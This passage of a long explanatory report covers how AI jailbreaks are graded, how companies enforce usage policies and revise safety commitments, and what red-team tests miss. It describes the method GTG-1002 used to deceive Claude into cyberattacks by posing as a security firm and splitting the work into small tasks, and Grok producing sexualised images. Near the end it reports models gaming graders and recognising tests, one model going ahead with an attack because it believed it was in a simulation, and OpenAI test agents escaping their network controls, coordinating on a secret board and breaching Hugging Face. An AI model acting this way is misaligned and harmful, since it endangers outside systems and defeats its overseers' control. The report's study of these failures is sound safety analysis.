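This is reasonable for Log4Shell, because the improved tools also help defenders, who have had years to repair their systems. It is less reassuring when a jailbreak is compared with other AI models. Suppose Fable can find a certain kind of flaw only when jailbroken, and a new open-weight model can then find it without a jailbreak. The severity rating of Fable's jailbreak drops to zero because the jailbreak no longer adds much to the danger. But the danger has grown, since anyone can now download a model that finds the flaw.

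Weak safeguards at one company can lower the rated severity of jailbreaks at another in the same way. If an attacker can easily jailbreak Grok to do a task, they gain little from a jailbreak that gets Claude to do it. The lower rating reflects this accurately, but it means that each company's standards can slip along with those of its least careful competitor.

The companies knew about this problem before the dispute over Fable. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it can hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline responds to events, but it can allow "risk creep", the Forum's term for a gradual rise in the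 accepted level of risk.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also has a moving baseline. It is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* in Tom's Hardware. Like Anthropic's scale, it covers only cybersecurity.

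The framework has four ratings, each from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Graders combine the four ratings into a final grade that runs from low to critical.

| Rating | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable in cyberattacks as a model without safeguards |
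| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other factors. Presumably this means that a jailbreak with no gain can't be rated high just because it is easy to use, and one with a very large gain can't be rated low just because it is hard to find. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic to knock it offline. Criminals can already buy such attacks on the black market, so a jailbreak that provides one earns points for capability gain only if the attack is better than those already for sale.

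The Forum says a rating of zero means that the company should handle a jailbreak through ordinary policies and existing ratings for software flaws, and stresses that it doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless. This wording is more careful than Anthropic's "informational", which suggests that nobody needs to do anything.

OpenAI's automated search of GPT-5.6 shows that a jailbreak can rate much higher on one measure than on another. Before the repair, the best jailbreak it found would probably have rated three for capability gain, but the huge amount of computing the search used suggests a zero for ease of discovery. But AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in the same model much more easily. A discovery rating reflects how someone found one jailbreak, and someone else may find an easier route.

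The two ends of the capability-gain rating also use different baselines. Graders compare the jailbroken model with the other tools an attacker could use to decide whether a jailbreak rates a zero, and with a model that has no safeguards to decide whether it rates a three. A jailbreak that completely unlocked a weak model could qualify for both ratings. The Forum may intend graders to give the lower rating in such cases, but a final version should make that clear.

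Microsoft's view of severity suggests a further gap in the framework. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft, a member of the Forum, thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak might make a basic chatbot write a nasty paragraph but make an agent connected to a company's systems leak customer records. A scale for techniques can help a developer decide what to repair first, but the company using the agent would still need to work out its own risk.

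Some people also distrust the framework's origins. Tom's Hardware found it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. Techzine had complained in July that Anthropic was trying to set the rules for the whole industry. A common scale is useful only if companies agree on it, so the similarity isn't a fault in itself. But Anthropic has just suffered from an outsider's harsh judgement of its product, so it has an obvious interest in how future judgements are made.

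An older way of scoring jailbreaks shows that capability gain isn't the only possible starting point. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes the formula that this bug-bounty programme uses:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of AI companies whose models the jailbreak works on, M is the share of models, R is the share of subjects it can cover, and F measures the quality of the forbidden answers. In 0DIN's worked example, a jailbreak that works on three of five companies' models and seven of ten models overall, covers two of three subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality scores 6.95 out of 10. The score rises as a jailbreak works on more companies' models. On the newer scales, a jailbreak's capability gain can fall to zero if those models already offer attackers the same abilities. 0DIN's score is better for measuring how widespread a weakness is, and the newer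 scales are better for estimating how much one company's failure helps an attacker.

### Can companies grade their own flaws?

Involving the developer helps because it has the version of the model without safeguards, which graders need for measuring how much ability a jailbreak unlocks. The developer can also read the logs to find out whether anyone has used the technique, and it can act quickly. Anthropic has promised to start work on a temporary fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch the main channels for reports around the clock.

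But the developer also loses money if the grade is high. It can benefit from grading itself without lying, because it can choose which weaker models to use for comparison, how much help to give them, and how hard to look for more harmful uses of the same technique. If it stops looking early, the capability gain will probably come out lower. The rule that scoring ends at zero makes these choices more important, because a single favourable judgement can settle the grade.

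The other parties in June had interests too. Axios describes the episode as part of a long-running battle between the Trump administration and Anthropic over what its models can do and how people may use them. The government's directive didn't give specific details of its concern, and the officials never published evidence that would let outsiders check their judgement. A government agency is therefore a better judge of how serious a jailbreak is only if it publishes its evidence and reasoning.

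CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for judging how serious a jailbreak is. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and variations on it, and try it on models across the industry. They would then rate its severity and choose a response to match, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. In June, this process would have independently checked Anthropic's comparison with weaker models and provided some evidence about whether the gap went further than Amazon had shown.

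CNAS also suggests four measures. Three, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly correspond to Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth is a useful addition for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps. UK AISI's early jailbreak of Fable 5 would score high on depth, although it received far less attention than Amazon's finding.

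Grading jailbreaks also depends on people reporting them. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many independent researchers never report flaws, partly because they lack legal protection, and that others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. They recommend a central body to pass standardized reports to every affected company. This body could also help grade jailbreaks, because it would learn whether the same technique works on other companies' models.

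Anthropic has taken some steps towards outside checks. It opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing. It also wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Until such rules exist, Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, so a finding it wrongly rates as harmless may never reach anyone who could correct the rating.

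## Why do usage policies and company commitments give way under pressure?

AI companies write usage policies to bind their customers and safety frameworks to bind themselves, and they are usually the ones who enforce both.

### How companies enforce rules for users

A usage policy is part of the contract with the customer. Under xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), for example, anyone who uses the Grok chatbot agrees to the rules and can lose their account for breaking them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts such policies with model cards, documents that list uses a model isn't meant for but have no legal force.

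When Anthropic writes its rules, it considers physical, psychological, economic, and societal harm, as well as harm to people's autonomy. It also considers how likely each misuse is and how far it could spread. Staff may warn users who break the rules, or close their accounts in severe cases. Investigators look for unusual spikes in an account's activity, compare what they find with outside data, and watch forums where hackers talk.

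Losing an account is a mild punishment for a criminal or a spy, but a serious one for a business whose product depends on the model.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, and confirms that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

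The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software then divided each attack into small technical jobs, so Claude worked on each job without seeing the purpose of the whole attack. Many of these jobs would have been acceptable if the targets had consented, and Claude had only the operators' word that they had.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. At its peak, the operation sent several requests per second. This speed helped the attackers, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection, and a group that worked more slowly would probably have been harder to notice.

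Anthropic detected the operation only after the group had broken into some organisations. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, so some accounts may have stayed active for part of that time. The report gives no start date, so nobody outside the company can work out how long the attackers went unnoticed.

The enforcement still led Anthropic to notify affected organisations and the authorities, improve its cyber classifiers and begin building an earlier warning system. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Such mistakes will slow attackers less as models become more reliable.

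Almost everything public about the campaign, including the 80–90% estimate, comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it without the logs. Still, the company had little to gain from admitting that spies had used its product to break into government agencies. The case wasn't a rarity either, as a catalogue entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 numbered threat groups.

### Grok and the images of real people

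In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly from its account on the social network X. These users did not have to deceive Grok, whereas GTG-1002 had to deceive a model that would otherwise have refused.

xAI, which made Grok and owned X, had a policy against much of this. Its rules of January 2025 barred users from depicting real people "in a pornographic manner", sexualising children or violating anyone's privacy. They didn't specifically mention undressing people, and a picture of someone in a bikini can humiliate them without being pornographic. But no such doubt existed about children. On 2 January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, in apparent violation of the policy.

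In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and a slightly longer period and estimated that there were about three million sexualised images.

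The group estimated its best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, by finding 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000 and scaling up to the total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500. The group also counted people in underwear or swimwear, so the figure isn't a count of illegal images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which the sample can't support. Even 18,500 sexualised images of children would be appalling for a service whose policy banned all of them.

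Elon Musk, who runs the company, said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He added that the model refuses illegal requests and that the company immediately fixes any bug that "adversarial hacking" exposes. But most users had simply asked for the images. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

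According to the same investigation, Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular and promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the chatbot. The company relaxed its guardrails on sexual material. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. X's main tool against child abuse images compares uploads with a database of known ones, so it wouldn't automatically catch a picture that Grok had just made.

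Many of these details come from anonymous former employees, who may have grievances, but the commercial result is easier to check. According to the research firm Sensor Tower, average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period in December. The scandal seems to have brought in customers, at least at first, so the company had a financial reason to act slowly.

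### Which Grok images the fixes covered

The company first responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. This greatly reduced the number of images, though critics said the company was now charging for the abuse.

On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The block it announced on generating new images of real people in such clothing applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images with leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still made sexual content in private.

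By August 2026, the written rule was much clearer. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), published under the company's new name, forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering their images to show them in an intimate or sexual context, which closes the gap left by the word "pornographic". But the rule is still addressed to users, even though the company's own software makes the images. Reuters had found that Grok kept producing sexualised pictures even when users said the people in them hadn't consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

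A usage policy can't make up for a product that readily does what the policy forbids. xAI could have banned every user who asked for such an image, but that would have meant punishing people for using a feature that xAI had built and its owner was publicly joking about.

### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

OpenAI faced a different difficulty in June 2025, when it had to decide whether to tell anyone else about a dangerous user after detecting them and enforcing its policy.

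OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content, and human reviewers examined it. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police*, the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated whether to notify the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, adds that some of the employees wanted to, but the leadership decided against it. OpenAI closed the account.

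On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before taking her own life, as DW reported. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack. The company confirmed that its staff had considered a referral in 2025 and decided the conversations didn't warrant one (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026).

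OpenAI's rule for reporting an account required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the newer rules, OpenAI would have reported the account.

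The letter dates the work on those criteria to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old rule. If OpenAI didn't do one, it missed a fairly easy chance to reconsider this case, because reviewers had already done the hard work of finding the account.

The ban also failed. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public. Even a successful ban prevents the company from seeing what the person is planning, so someone banned for threatening violence may become harder to monitor when monitoring is most needed.

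There are still good reasons for a high threshold for referring users to police. OpenAI argued that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, and people may stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning an attack. A rule that catches 40 of the 50 but wrongly refers one in 100,000 of the other users would send police to about 5,000 innocent people, or 125 for every attacker it caught.

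That calculation is a strong argument against letting software call the police, but it applies less strongly to the June decision, because the software and reviewers had already narrowed hundreds of millions of users down to one whose account the reviewers thought should be closed. The share of people planning an attack is surely much higher among those banned for violent content than among users in general, though still low.

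A better rule would probably depend on whether trained reviewers see a serious risk of violence, even if the user hasn't named a date or place. It could also include a step between not reporting the user and making an emergency call, such as contacting a specialist police unit that can check whether the person has weapons or a history of threats. OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. It now consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases and has promised the Canadian police a direct contact.

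Nobody knows whether a report in June would have prevented the attack eight months later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not making the report. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

### When a company rewrites its own promises

Users broke the rules in all three of these cases. A safety framework binds only the company, which can stay in compliance by changing the text.

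In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that with a narrower promise. Transformer reported that Anthropic now commits to pausing only when it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

Anthropic's reason is that one careful company can't slow the industry down. If it stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses the influence and research that come from working on leading models. This is a serious argument, because FAR.AI's test shows that safeguards can differ widely between companies, and so it matters which company leads.

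But the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise in a close race, when a company is most tempted to take risks. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. If several companies each wait for a comfortable lead before stopping, probably none will stop, even if all would prefer a general pause.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a related clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

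These conditions make the clause considerably better than an unconditional exemption, and the public announcement would let outsiders object. The condition on overall risk is the weakest because its baseline can shift, as it can in the scales for rating jailbreaks. After one reckless release, several companies could loosen their rules one after another, and each could reasonably argue that it had added little to the danger.

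Many people cited the original promises as evidence that the industry could regulate itself, and the later versions support that claim much less well. A defender of both changes could fairly say that an honest, limited promise is better than a grand one that the company would break. If a framework predicts what a company will do, governments can plan for the cases it doesn't cover.

### The Defense Department's pressure on Anthropic

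Pressure comes from governments as well as rivals. In early 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court, and the first rulings, in March and April, favored different sides.

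The department argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces operate, not a supplier's terms of service. Many people who dislike a company limiting a democratic government will have some sympathy with that. Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets alone, and that surveillance law doesn't yet account for what AI can do with data the government may legally buy.

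Whoever was right about the two uses, the dispute shows how expensive a usage rule can become when the customer is a government. Anthropic kept its restrictions even though it risked losing contracts well beyond the one in dispute. A company with less money or fewer other customers might have given in. Competitors that see a supplier punished for a restriction also have a reason never to write one.

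Anthropic and the government have continued to work together in other areas, such as trusted access, but that cooperation doesn't settle whether a supplier may restrict how the armed forces use its model.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies don't always give way. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI's staff decided that they couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, with a system that reads the model's reasoning and can interrupt risky activity.

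In this case the framework worked much as its writers intended. It described a danger in advance, and when a test suggested that the danger might be present, the company acted within a day, without waiting for proof. The pause also affected development, which customers don't see and which the company could easily have continued.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after an accident in which an agent got round its internet restrictions. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Anthropic's ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks small by comparison, though the company's November pause on releasing new advanced models looks larger.

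Shelving a finished model is costly, and no American law required it, so the decision is the best evidence that a leading company will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. Commercial motives may also have played a part. An agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product, and OpenAI had suffered months of embarrassing publicity over its agents. A company in that position may expect another incident to hurt it more than caution would.

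Unlike the abandoned promises, the pauses also each followed a specific, recent result, such as a test score or an accident, that managers would have found hard to explain away. Anthropic's old pledge concerned a future situation in which the evidence might be unclear and a rival might be weeks ahead. Companies seem better at stopping for a known problem than at stopping because they can't show that a model is safe, though a few months of pauses are not much evidence for a general rule.

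In every case, the company also decided when to start again. Astra's rollout began on 3 September, four weeks after OpenAI announced the first pause. OpenAI itself judged whether the improvements made in that time were sufficient, and they may well have been.

### What would make the rules binding

Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

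Outside auditors would still be an improvement. They could check whether a company ran the tests its framework requires and whether it ignored the results. They would need access to internal records and, because the company pays them, some protection against dismissal for an unwelcome report.

Auditing alone doesn't stop companies from rewriting their commitments. If a company weakens its framework in February, an auditor who arrives in March can only certify that it follows the weaker version. A law could require companies to give notice of any change, publish the reasons, and keep the old rule in force for models already in training. A stronger law would require a regulator's consent to the change.

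The Grok case is a useful test of legal enforcement because European regulators already had power over X. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But platforms write their own assessments, and the duty is easy to evade if they choose which products to include. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the site. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

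Enforcement has also been slow. The European Commission announced its investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and it was still open in early December. The British regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened its own on 12 January and in October still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law.

British law also had a gap. It covered Grok's account on X, but Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok service because of the way the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. Even so, Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* lists several changes the company made after talking to the regulator. It restricted images of real people in revealing clothing on the separate service, blocked people with British internet addresses from making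 pornography there, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. A regulator that can impose a large fine may get a company to change its product long before imposing one, even in areas outside the regulator's powers.

These changes also show the limits of national enforcement, since some apply only to users in Britain. In January, X had likewise limited part of its block to places where the images were illegal, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app.

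The EU has since adopted a more direct rule. From 2 December 2026, companies in the EU may not sell, put into service or use AI systems that digitally undress people without their consent. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* reports that the Commission also told Google, Apple and Meta to check that their services don't offer banned apps.

Vergnolle doubts that a new ban is the best answer when regulators haven't yet vigorously enforced the existing law. Her concern is reasonable, since a second unenforced rule would be no better than the first, but the ban should be easier to enforce. To win under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must show that X assessed or reduced its risks inadequately, and the two sides can argue at length about what was adequate. Under the ban, an investigator can ask the product to undress someone in an image and see whether it does.

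A rule that simple is harder to write for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because much of the relevant knowledge is dual use and expert testers nearly always find some jailbreak. A law could instead require companies to follow their published frameworks, let outsiders test their safeguards, and report serious failures by a deadline. The EU's AI Act does some of this. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

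These powers are new, and judging by the Grok investigation, the Commission may take a year or more over a difficult case. Leading companies now release a new generation of models every few months. The Commission could therefore fine a company for a weak safeguard after the company has withdrawn the model, though the prospect of a fine might still influence how the company builds the next one.

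## What do stress tests miss, and what harm have they done?

A regulator can enforce a rule about safeguards only if someone can tell whether the safeguards work, and most of that evidence comes from red-team tests. A successful jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a weakness, but many failed attacks are much weaker evidence that they have none. In 2026, some tests also caused harm when AI models under evaluation broke into real organisations' computers.

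### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Testers have limited time, and some attackers are more skilled than they are. Experts found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's cascade that participants in its bounty program had missed. Launching a model also exposes it to far more people than any company could hire to test it.

Testers also learn only about the kinds of requests they try. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use. A test that stopped at the first refusal would miss a model that complies later in the conversation.

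Grading can go wrong too. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A model that tricks the scoring program can look more capable than it is. Grading errors can also hide jailbreaks in safeguard tests, as FAR.AI found when it checked its own graders.

Even an accurate test result may not apply to the version of a product on sale. AISI never checked the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and companies often adjust their classifiers after launch.

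Outsiders also depend on what the company agrees to release. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't tell whether the review changed anything.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of testing a finished model. In a recent Anthropic evaluation, however, a similar belief made a model behave worse. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its planned attack would be wrong on the real internet, then mistakenly convinced itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead. This shows that a leading model's conduct can depend on whether it believes it is in a test, though not that the model hides bad behaviour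 from testers. The problem probably affects a model's own refusals more than a separate classifier that only scores text.

### What testers should write down first

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for developers. First, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. Second, it lists the safeguards it plans to use, including those that keep dangerous people out and those that keep the other protections effective over time. Third, it gathers evidence, and AISI wants outsiders to collect some of this or assess what the developer has collected. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments. Fifth, it combines everything into a written justification, which outside experts can criticise, and decides whether the case is good enough.

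The first step matters most for interpreting published results. OpenAI aims to make universal jailbreaks slow to find but gives no figure for how slow, so nobody can say whether six hours of expert work is a pass or a failure. A company that sets its requirement before the test finds it harder to call whatever result it gets a success.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to work out how much protection is enough, which the five steps don't cover. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In this one, an imaginary developer argues that its model doesn't raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a chosen threshold. The attackers are assumed to be novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

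### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The results give a curve for each red-teamer, showing how the number of requests fulfilled changes with the time spent evading safeguards.

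Account bans are handled separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. Instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If that takes three days and a tester would have lost four accounts, the developer adds 12 days to that tester's time. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them to cover longer attempts.

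The next step is to work out how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success would grow over time with an unprotected model. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice makes the same requests, in the same order, when the safeguards are on, but loses time evading them. In symbols:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, and Q is how many the novice would make per week without safeguards. E(r), which comes from the red team, is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for those r requests. p_pre is the chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and p_post is the chance with them.

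Suppose a novice makes 10 requests per week for a project that needs 100, and has a 5% chance of success by the end. Without safeguards, the project takes 10 weeks. If evading the safeguards for all 100 requests adds 30 weeks, the novice needs 40 weeks to reach the same 5% chance.

Many people would give up before then, so the developer also needs an estimate of how long attackers are willing to persist. The expected harm per year is:

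R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average harm from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they will invest, and the integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. To find the risk the model adds, the developer calculates R for a world with the protected model and subtracts R for a world without the model.

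The table continues the example with invented figures of 20 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per successful attempt. It rests on the simplifying assumptions that anyone who gives up early fails and that continuing longer never raises the chance of success above 5%.

| Situation | Weeks needed for a 5% chance | Attackers who persist that long | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 50 | 2% | 20 |
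| Model without safeguards | 10 | 50% | 500 |
| Model with safeguards | 40 | 4% | 40 |

The unprotected model adds 480 expected deaths a year, and the protected one adds 20. A developer could compare those 20 deaths with its threshold, which it can't do with a refusal rate.

### How much of this is guesswork?

Only one of these inputs, E(r), comes from attacking the safeguards, and even that involves some extrapolation. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the harm from each success, how long attackers persist, and how well they would do without AI. Capability tests help with p_pre and Q, but estimating those also requires judgement.

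The guesses can easily matter more than the measurements. If 8% rather than 4% of attackers in the example would persist for 40 weeks, the expected deaths rise from 40 to 80, and the risk the model adds triples from 20 to 60. No amount of red-teaming would reveal that the guess about attackers' patience was wrong.

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They recommend cautious estimates throughout, but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The method is still useful with poor inputs, because it makes the developer write down its guesses where others can dispute them.

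A universal jailbreak also matters a lot in this formula, because E(r) hardly rises once an attacker has one. If attackers could find one in six hours, as AISI's experts did with GPT-5.5, the safeguards would add less than a day to a project lasting weeks. A novice would presumably need much longer than AISI, and bans could add more time, but a company would have to show both.

The estimate is valid only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues thought models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That claim is weaker after a year in which models openly reasoned about whether their surroundings were real, so a developer would need new evidence for it.

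### Updating the estimate after release

The red team keeps working after launch, perhaps through a permanent bounty. They may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as an attacker could. Whenever they find a quicker way past the safeguards, E(r) falls and the developer recalculates the risk. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as a continuous signal of risk. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

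Clymer and colleagues gave their imaginary developer a month to respond, and tested that limit by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. The risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to finish their projects, so a month was fast enough. The researchers assumed that news of the jailbreak wouldn't inspire more people to try, which seems optimistic.

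Clymer and colleagues admit that their approach works poorly when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when the harm follows within days. Many cyberattacks are that fast. In one of the 2026 test accidents, a model's malicious software ran on 15 outside computer systems in about an hour.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models. The main one was an unreleased research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards and ran behind controls meant to keep them off the internet. They got past those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)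 says the agents coordinated on a secret messaging board. They also reached other outside systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first appeared in May, more than two months before the breach. The company concluded that alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) had failed as badly as security.

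OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that the system-level guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe, but the company hadn't applied them to the tests. Besides the training pauses, it planned tighter network controls, automated security testing, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and a central team process for handling incidents.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out most of the two months in which OpenAI might have prevented it, so the public mainly has the company's word for what went wrong then. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general saying the breach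 was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's internal records may become public if the case goes far enough.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

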